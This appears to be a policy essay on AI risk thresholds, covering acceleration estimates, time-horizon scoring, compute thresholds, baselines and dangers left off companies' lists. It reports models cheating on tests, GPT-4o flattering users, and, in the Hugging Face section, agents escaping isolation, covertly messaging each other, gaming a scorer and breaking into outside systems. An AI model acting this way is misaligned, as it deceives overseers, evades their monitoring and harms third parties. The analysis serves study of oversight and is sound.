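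The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, have been rising by about 15 points a year. Suppose the pace doubles to 30 points, and that individual models typically land two points above or below the trend. After one month, the new trend is only 1.25 points above the old one, so a model could score that high by chance even if the pace hadn't changed. The table assumes one new model at the start and another every two months, and uses only these models to estimate the new pace.

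| Months of data | Gap between the old and new trends | Likely range of the estimate (95 per cent) if the true pace is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 points | −3 to 63 points a year |
| 4 | 5 points | 13 to 47 |
| 6 | 7.5 points | 19 to 41 |
| 12 | 15 points | 26 to 34 |

After four months, the range still includes 15. After six, testers have about an 80 per cent chance of showing that the pace has risen above 15, but by then developers have made as much progress as they would have made in a year at the old rate. A fivefold increase, as in OpenAI's Critical level, would show within about two months, but in that time developers would have made ten months' progress at the old rate. The test is therefore always somewhat late, and a developer that wanted time to prepare would have to act on a smaller increase.

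The test is also much better at distinguishing a doubling from no change than from a slightly smaller increase. On the same assumptions, distinguishing a pace of 30 from one of 28.5 would take about three years of data.

### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

That small difference mattered in the autumn of 2026. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 seeming plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling, which could mean either that the pace hadn't doubled or that it hadn't stayed doubled for long enough.

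Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own estimate from November. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

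So the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, but it isn't enough to show whether the pace has doubled. The answer also depends on which models are included. By Mowshowitz's account, the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 with the most recent internal models, and someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

The baseline matters just as much. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.5 times as fast as in Anthropic's, then 1.9 becomes about 2.9 (1.9 × 1.5), and the model is well over the threshold. If progress was slower in METR's period than in Anthropic's, the model may be under the threshold.

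Careful readers disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed its thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that "in the coming weeks" the company would give its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

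Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that anyone had lost control. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it, but people still directed the work. Crossing a pace threshold means that safety researchers have less time to find and fix problems. The danger depends on how much safety research speeds up too, which the index doesn't measure.

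### One model, three time horizons

A threshold could instead use METR's time horizon, among the best-known measures of what AI agents can do alone. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, then works out how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a specialist two hours.

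A model's time horizon seems suited to a fixed threshold because it's a single number in familiar units, but it can vary widely with the scoring method. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Stricter scoring gave lower results. If a regulator had required stronger protections at 40 hours, a working week, the model would be far below the threshold on the first figure and above it on the other two. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, since the strictest and most lenient scoring would put the model on opposite sides of any threshold between 12 and 270 hours.

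It isn't obvious whether a model that cheats on a test should fail it. The model hasn't shown that it can do the task, so a failing mark seems fair. But it may have cheated only because that was easier than doing the task honestly, and then a failing mark understates its ability. The mark also lowers the model's score for breaking the rules to get the result it wants, which is the behaviour that a threshold for loss of control is supposed to catch.

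METR could remove this ambiguity by fixing the scoring rule in advance, but the uncertainty would remain. It had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and only the lowest of the three figures falls within that limit.

### Could conduct be the line?

Someone might argue that a threshold doesn't require measuring capabilities. If an agent has permission to work on three computers and breaks into a fourth, something has clearly gone wrong, whatever its capabilities. A developer could promise in advance not to release any model that leaves its authorised scope. This rule would not require an estimate of harm, and it would cover the model's tendencies, which a capability threshold leaves out. Incidents in ordinary use would count as well as test results, so a model couldn't pass simply by recognising the tests.

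OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best case for this view. In late September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release it planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI wrote in November that it had held the model back. The company gave up the launch because of the model's behaviour, with no dispute about its test scores, in points or hours.

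But OpenAI's framework had no threshold for misalignment, so the company could have decided the other way without breaking a written promise. The word "reliably" also doesn't indicate how often the model failed. It could have failed in one run out of 20 or one out of 20,000, and a company under pressure might accept the second rate.

A workable rule would have to settle this beforehand, for example by requiring 3,000 varied test runs without a serious departure from scope. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs would then pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer might find that harsh, but could fix the problem and try again.

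If a model fails a test and the developer trains it until it passes, the training may only have taught it to behave well in tests. Outside testers could reduce this risk by using new tasks. They would also need a written definition of what the agent is allowed to do, because instructions to agents are often vague. They would need to define a "serious" violation too, because opening an unnecessary file isn't as bad as attacking another company.

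A conduct rule also takes effect only after a model has misbehaved. This is acceptable when early failures are small and visible, but much less so if a model behaves well until it has the ability and opportunity to do great damage, which is one of the main concerns about loss of control. A conduct rule would therefore need a capability threshold as well, to mark the point at which good behaviour in tests is no longer enough.

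The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned public release, but not all of the danger comes from release. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity chart, published in November, also includes GPT-6.2 and an internal model with an even better score. A rule about release would not apply to that internal model until OpenAI wanted to offer it to customers, even if the company was already using it extensively.

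## How quickly do thresholds and their tests go out of date?

A threshold is out of date when it no longer identifies models that need stronger protections, not just because a model has crossed it. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical only about seven months after it first treated a model as High for cybersecurity. That left little time to prepare, but the Critical threshold still identified a model that needed stronger protections.

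A threshold or its test can go out of date in four ways. The test may saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The proxy, which is whatever a test or law measures in place of danger, may become a worse indicator of it. The baseline that developers use to measure uplift may change. Or the danger itself may change, for instance because defences improve. Some of these changes leave a threshold too low and others too high.

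### Tests that run out of room

Saturation is the easiest kind of ageing to see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a like-for-like basis. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for danger, but a 50 per cent threshold set in March would have looked remote, and the leading model would have passed it within six months.

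Tests of cyber skills have aged quickly too. Like METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks time horizons, but for cyber tasks and at an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

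The revision makes a large difference to anyone planning protections. Suppose a government had decided in November 2025 that models would become dangerous once they could complete tasks eight times as long as they could then, which is three doublings. It would have had two years to prepare if each doubling took 8 months, but only 14 months if each took 4.7 months.

Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the test has little room left to measure stronger models. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

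AISI keeps the token limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the test usable for longer and makes new results comparable with old ones, but the results then understate what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens. This compromise is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it could be a serious mistake in a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

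A result can go out of date even without a new model. AISI later received an updated version of Mythos Preview, which completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

A saturated test can still show that a model is past a low threshold, but it can't help anyone set a higher one. AISI is developing harder cyber tests. A regulator that had set a threshold on an old test would have to work out the equivalent score on a new one.

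### Why compute thresholds decay

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of how a proxy can go out of date. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

Computation appealed to officials because it was easy to count and because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. The two thresholds also suited the models of the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold covered the strongest models of 2023. The American threshold was higher than the computation used to train any model then known and would apply mainly to the next generation.

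Better algorithms weaken both thresholds, because developers can achieve the same results with less computation. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10^24, which is far below the EU's threshold. A model that took 10^26 FLOP could be matched with 10^25 after about two years and one month.

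AI may make compute thresholds go out of date faster. Pachocki expects that AI could help find fundamental improvements in training methods as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, a developer could match an existing model two years later with a hundredth of the computation.

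The thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model. A model's chance of completing an attack may be very different if the attacker lets it use 100 million tokens rather than 2.5 million, but its training computation is the same in both cases.

Even among one company's models, more training computation doesn't always mean more capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was more capable, so a regulator who ranked the two by training computation would have ranked them in the wrong order.

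Compute thresholds can still be useful as a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues gave them. A filter can flag many harmless models and still work, as long as it also flags the dangerous ones. But as efficiency improves, a compute threshold becomes more likely to miss a dangerous model from a developer with a modest budget.

Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would avoid part of the problem, because a better algorithm that makes a model predict text more accurately also lowers its perplexity, however little computation the model took to produce. But perplexity doesn't measure gains from reasoning, so the limit would still go out of date as developers found better ways to use the same underlying model. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*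 (2026).

### Safety tests drift too

When Anthropic wrote its first thresholds in September 2023, language models were, in Anthropic's words, "essentially chat interfaces". By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. A question-and-answer test may still measure a model's knowledge accurately but miss most of what an attacker could now do with the model.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 published safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent covered only predefined risks, meaning dangers that researchers already knew about. A model can keep doing well on such a test while a new danger develops.

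The real-world meaning of a score can also change if people start using models differently. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by multiplying the share of harmful requests it answers by how common those requests are. On their figures, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, which made up about 1 in 2,000 real queries. It would therefore answer such a request about once in 90,000 queries. If these requests became ten times as common, the model would answer them ten times as often, but its refusal rate would still be 97.8 per cent.

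### Compared with what?

Uplift and marginal risk both depend on a baseline. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in that baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots. Other companies compare a new model with whatever people can already use. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, covers only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

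Available tools include other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models.

This baseline changes quickly. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a company uses the best downloadable model as its baseline, a capability it considered new in spring may therefore no longer count as new by winter.

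An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 2 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each new model makes success 1.3 times as likely as it was with the previous one. The threshold is crossed when the success rate doubles.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.6% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
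| Third | 4.4% | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Sixth | 9.7% | 4.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Tenth | 27.6% | 13.8 times | 1.3 times |

The third model crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed, but no model crosses it if the baseline moves, even though by the tenth model more than a quarter of novices succeed.

Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same point and adds that developers don't consistently say which kind of baseline they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, suggest that competition may make the problem worse, because companies compare themselves with one another while the total risk rises.

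Williams and colleagues point out that relaxing safeguards to match a rival leaves the total risk unchanged only if the risk doesn't grow with the number of users and two models together are no more dangerous than either alone. The company also has to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards, though it may struggle to judge its own. They accept that comparing with rivals has some intuitive appeal, but find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

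Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count models their competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They want developers to state increases in absolute rather than relative terms.

Even with a fixed baseline, OpenAI could weaken the protections on a model that stays over the threshold. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

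Once every leading model clearly beats a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, comparing models with that baseline no longer shows which new release adds the most danger. Developers could solve this by reporting a comparison with the 2021 tools, to show how much risk has built up, along with a comparison with current tools, to show how much one more release adds.

### When the danger itself changes

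A capability may become less dangerous if potential victims protect themselves better. In May 2026, AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that defenders had reported significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. AISI has also used leading models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems, as described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. If defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, a model from May 2026 could do less damage in 2027, even though its test scores would be the same.

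The effect could be large. Anterola and colleagues calculated that better cyber defences would more than halve the added harm from public access, but they assumed the improvement in defences rather than measuring it.

The documented cases mostly show the danger growing. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Models also improved between the two cases, so the cases don't show how much of the change came from attackers learning to use models better.

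Careful wording can help a threshold stay current as defences improve. One of Meta's cyber thresholds, for example, refers to an attack on a fully patched company network that follows best security practice. As best practice improves, a model has to do more to cross the threshold, so Meta doesn't need to amend the text, but it would need to update the test, because a simulated network built in 2025 has the defences of 2025. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, although AISI plans to add some.

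Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits OpenAI proposed on 30 November could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

### Results that are old when they arrive

Even a good test's results may come too late. The large laboratory trial with novices, which found no significant uplift on its main measure, began in June 2025, and its results came out eight months later, in February 2026. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, it would have quadrupled in that time.

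Researchers were still relying on the trial in September 2026, 15 months after it began. The table shows how far models would have advanced by each date at three rates of progress.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length by February 2026 | Growth by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 times | 3.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 3.3 times | 9.1 times |
| 4 months | 4 times | 13.5 times |

These rates come from software and cyber tasks, so they don't mean that models became four times as helpful in a laboratory. Models might have improved much less at explaining how to handle cells. The trial didn't test the newer models, so its results can't show whether this is true.

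The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial shows that a model from mid-2025 gives dangerous help, stronger models released later probably do too. If the trial shows little help, that result applies only to the models tested.

A safety margin can cover some of the delay. But if effective compute grows ninefold a year, developers will use up a sixfold margin, like the one in Anthropic's first policy, in just under ten months. The laboratory trial took longer than that from planning to publication.

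### Does an outdated threshold err towards caution?

Supporters of early thresholds can reply that old thresholds are usually too low for newer models. If models keep improving, a capability threshold that was roughly right in 2024 will cover every leading model by 2026, including some that are harmless. Developers will then apply more protections than necessary, which is tolerable if the protections impose little burden. Anthropic, for instance, kept its ASL-3 protections on later models without proof that they were necessary.

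This reply doesn't work for compute thresholds, which become less cautious as algorithms improve. A model that matches a 10^25 FLOP model with a ninth of the computation falls below the EU's threshold, however dangerous it is. Moving baselines also become less cautious over time, because each new model raises the standard the next one has to beat.

The reply is also weak when the required response is expensive. People inside the company can then reasonably argue that a threshold is outdated, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them from people who simply want to release the model.

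Finally, an old threshold may leave a developer relying on outdated protections. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in 2025, and its developer adds filters good enough to stop novices from misusing it. By 2027 a much stronger model can also help experts, but it is over the same threshold, so the developer applies the same filters and complies fully with its framework. Only a higher threshold or a scheduled review would prompt the developer to do more, and if the test has saturated, it can't show when a model reaches the higher threshold.

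## Can a model pass every threshold and still be dangerous?

A developer can test only for dangers that someone has identified, but a model's total risk also includes every other way it could cause harm. A reassuring result on a biology test is a reason to lower the estimated risk of biological attacks, but it gives little reason to lower the estimate for dangers the developer didn't test.

The table uses invented estimates for a model that a company wants to release to everyone.

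| Source of risk | Yearly chance of a catastrophe, estimated before testing | Estimate after the model passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks | 3 in 1,000 | 0.3 in 1,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 in 1,000 | 0.4 in 1,000 |
| Automated AI research | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 in 1,000 |
| Everything unlisted | 4 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Total | 12 in 1,000 | 4.8 in 1,000 |

The tests were worth running because they cut the estimated total by more than half. But a reader who takes "below all thresholds" to mean "safe" will count only the first three rows, which add up to 0.8 in 1,000, a sixth of the total. Even if better tests removed another nine-tenths of the listed risk, the total would fall only from 4.8 to about 4.1 in 1,000.

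The mistake does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose risk rises in proportion to the number of users, and the company would have released an untested model to only a tenth of its users, at a risk of 1.2 in 1,000. After the tests, it releases the model to everyone, believing the risk is only 0.8 in 1,000. The actual risk is 4.8 in 1,000, four times that of the limited release.

Passing the tests may slightly lower the risk of harms that the thresholds don't cover, because a model too weak to help with any listed danger is probably too weak to do much harm in other ways. This was more reassuring for the models of 2023 than it is for those of 2026, and it never applied to harms that take little ability, such as flattering someone who needs to hear the truth.

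### How dangers stay off the list

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has set thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. A danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability that leads to it. The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe, such as the deaths of thousands of people. It must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a harm that builds up slowly counts only if nobody could feasibly remedy it.

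Some filter of this kind is necessary, because no company can prepare equally well for everything. The last criterion is also sensible, because a company can notice a harm that builds up slowly and change the model, whereas it has to prepare in advance for a harm it can't undo. But the company can correct a slow harm only if someone is watching for it and has the authority to act.

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, and a High rating in it would have blocked a model's release. The 2025 version removed the category. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may be useful, but under the framework no persuasion score would now block a release.

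OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it didn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which criterion it failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi could find only one technical reason for leaving it out, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that a framework should track risks long before they become problems. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) also noticed the removal, although several people praised the new version for its clearer categories.

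Other companies didn't have to make the same exclusion, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months later. In 2026, OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties, listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, although the EU's code calls for measurable tiers. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it.

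Other companies have left gaps too. Anthropic never set the cyber threshold it had postponed. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on explaining why they had left dangers out. Cohere did explain why it rejected thresholds for models that replicate themselves, saying that studies of the danger used immature methods and often lacked clear threat models.

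Immature science makes existing thresholds unreliable. It also shortens the list of thresholds, because companies drop the dangers they can't measure, as Cohere's reasoning and OpenAI's "measurable" criterion show. Readers then see fewer warnings in the areas where researchers know least.

### Small harms to many people

Ten days after OpenAI published its new framework, it updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

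OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery but, by its own account of the episode, had no specific test for it in its release process. Results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have stopped the update. thezvi described its High level as roughly the skill of someone who could change minds across a whole country, and a model can flatter people without being nearly that persuasive. The framework might not have applied anyway, because it covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had criticised the company in Fortune for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models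 adjusted with further training.

Harm to vulnerable users is more serious and harder to measure. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility, though it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse, and ChatGPT may have helped some of these users.

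A threshold would struggle to catch this kind of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot contributes to one death a year for every million users. With 800 million users, that would be 800 deaths a year and 4,000 in five years, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. But the deaths would happen separately, and a company that simulated 10,000 users for a year would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing none.

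No capability threshold covered either case, but both dangers were known. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it was studying how its models affected emotional well-being. But it had put the subject outside the framework, where a bad result didn't automatically block a release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks at first like a better example of a danger that nobody had listed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got out of isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no human had told them to.

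The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release.

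Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and it didn't improve their scores.

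OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected service and allowed testing to resume. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The attack began on 11 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

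Training may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

The outside investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The agreed scope did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary under the same title. Readers therefore depend mostly on OpenAI to learn what went wrong with the safeguards.

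### Missing threat models and badly handled ones

OpenAI had described much of this danger 15 months earlier, in its 2025 framework. Under the High level for cybersecurity, it warned that a model able to act alone for long periods might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misaligned models before any large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High since February 2026, so this wasn't a case of a model passing every threshold and then proving unexpectedly dangerous.

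The protections were weakest during testing. The framework tells testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. This makes the test more accurate, but with a model this capable it also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The framework was also vague about what its safeguards had to achieve. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against a misaligned model.

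One part of the incident, the cooperation between agents, did lack a proper threat model. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A threshold for what one agent can do may be much too high if hundreds of agents can share their discoveries. The framework's research topics included models that collude to undermine safeguards, but none of its thresholds covered agents in separate test runs combining their work.

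| Danger | Had OpenAI identified it? | Did a threshold cover it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes | No | No test before release, and the company released the model despite testers' doubts |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Yes, as a subject of study | No | Harm spread across many users, and safeguards weakened in long conversations |
| Agents escaping isolation | Yes | Yes, under cybersecurity | Weak containment, incomplete monitoring and warnings that didn't reach the right people |
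| Agents pooling work across tests | Only in general terms | No | Nobody had worked out how it could happen or how much it could add |

These cases support a narrower charge than the one critics usually make. None of the dangers was beyond anyone's imagination. OpenAI had left two known harms outside its thresholds, failed to contain a danger that it had listed, and overlooked how much worse that danger could become when agents worked together. A longer list would have helped with the first two only if it came with tests and consequences, and it would have done little for the third. (Four cases from one company can't show how common each kind of failure is, and nobody can make a table of the dangers that are still unknown.)

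### Was anyone falsely reassured?

Critics need to show more than that the thresholds omit some dangers. If everyone understands that a threshold covers only certain dangers, no one will conclude from a pass that the model is safe overall.

The best evidence of misplaced confidence comes from OpenAI's monitoring. In August OpenAI said that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and hadn't monitored all other uses of models with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* went further, reporting that the company had never monitored the model that escaped. Either way, OpenAI watched less closely where it expected less danger. But it based that expectation on a ranking of its own activities, not on a threshold result showing that the model was harmless. OpenAI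 also took false comfort from good results in the GPT-4o case, though these came from ordinary product tests.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may approve a model if the remaining risk is acceptable, which it judges by reviewing the tiers for each listed category. Unlisted risks have no obvious place in that review, so in practice they count as zero. Regulators could make the same error, because California's law and the EU's code both rely on frameworks that the companies write.

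However, this shows only that boards and regulators could be falsely reassured. Board papers, or correspondence between companies and officials, would be needed to show that someone had dropped a useful precaution because a model was under its thresholds. Researchers could also give two groups of officials different summaries of the same test results, one reading "below all thresholds" and the other adding a list of dangers that nobody tested for. If both groups asked for the same precautions, the claim that thresholds falsely reassure people would look weak.

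### Thresholds never claimed to be complete

Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that nobody claimed thresholds cover every danger, and that they can be useful without doing so. A footnote on the first page of OpenAI's framework says that the company's other safety work covers many less severe risks. Where the framework describes earlier models as safe to deploy, it limits that claim to the areas of risk it tracks. Koessler and colleagues also never expected a complete list of threats.

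This defends the tests well, but it is a weaker defence of leaving a danger to "other safety work". A threshold comes with a promise about what the company will do. When OpenAI moved persuasion to other safety work, it kept some protections but gave up the promise not to release a model that exceeded the threshold. After the GPT-4o update, the company evidently concluded that a looser arrangement wasn't enough for problems with a model's behaviour, because it said it would treat them as reasons to block a launch, much as it already did with other safety risks.

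Some protections work without a list of dangers to test for. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combined estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. Running a model on a truly isolated computer limits the harm it can do, whatever it tries. OpenAI has since redesigned its research systems so that one compromised part shouldn't by itself give access to the internet. But isolation helps only when a model would have to escape to cause harm, so it wouldn't protect a vulnerable user whom the company has invited to talk to the model. Touzet and colleagues also warn that firm guarantees about a model's own behaviour are hard to give while nobody can fully explain how the model works.

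### Looking for dangers without a list

Companies could search for risks that aren't on their lists, for example by giving outside specialists time with a model and no instructions about what to look for. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to doing this, and all scored between 0 and 10 per cent on the criterion. Amazon and G42 suggested that their red teams might come across new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks".

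Such a search could also give a rough estimate of how many problems remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams work separately, and one finds 20 problems while the other finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's problems, so it probably found about a quarter of all of them, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here the estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious problems, and it doesn't measure how serious the missing ones are. Still, a company will find it harder to call a model safe if it learns that it has probably missed half of the problems.

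Incident reports would help with dangers that start small. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log every case of serious misbehaviour and study the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major companies. But in OpenAI's case, someone had seen the warning signs in May, which shows that besides being recorded, a problem has to be reported to someone who can recognise what it means and stop the work.

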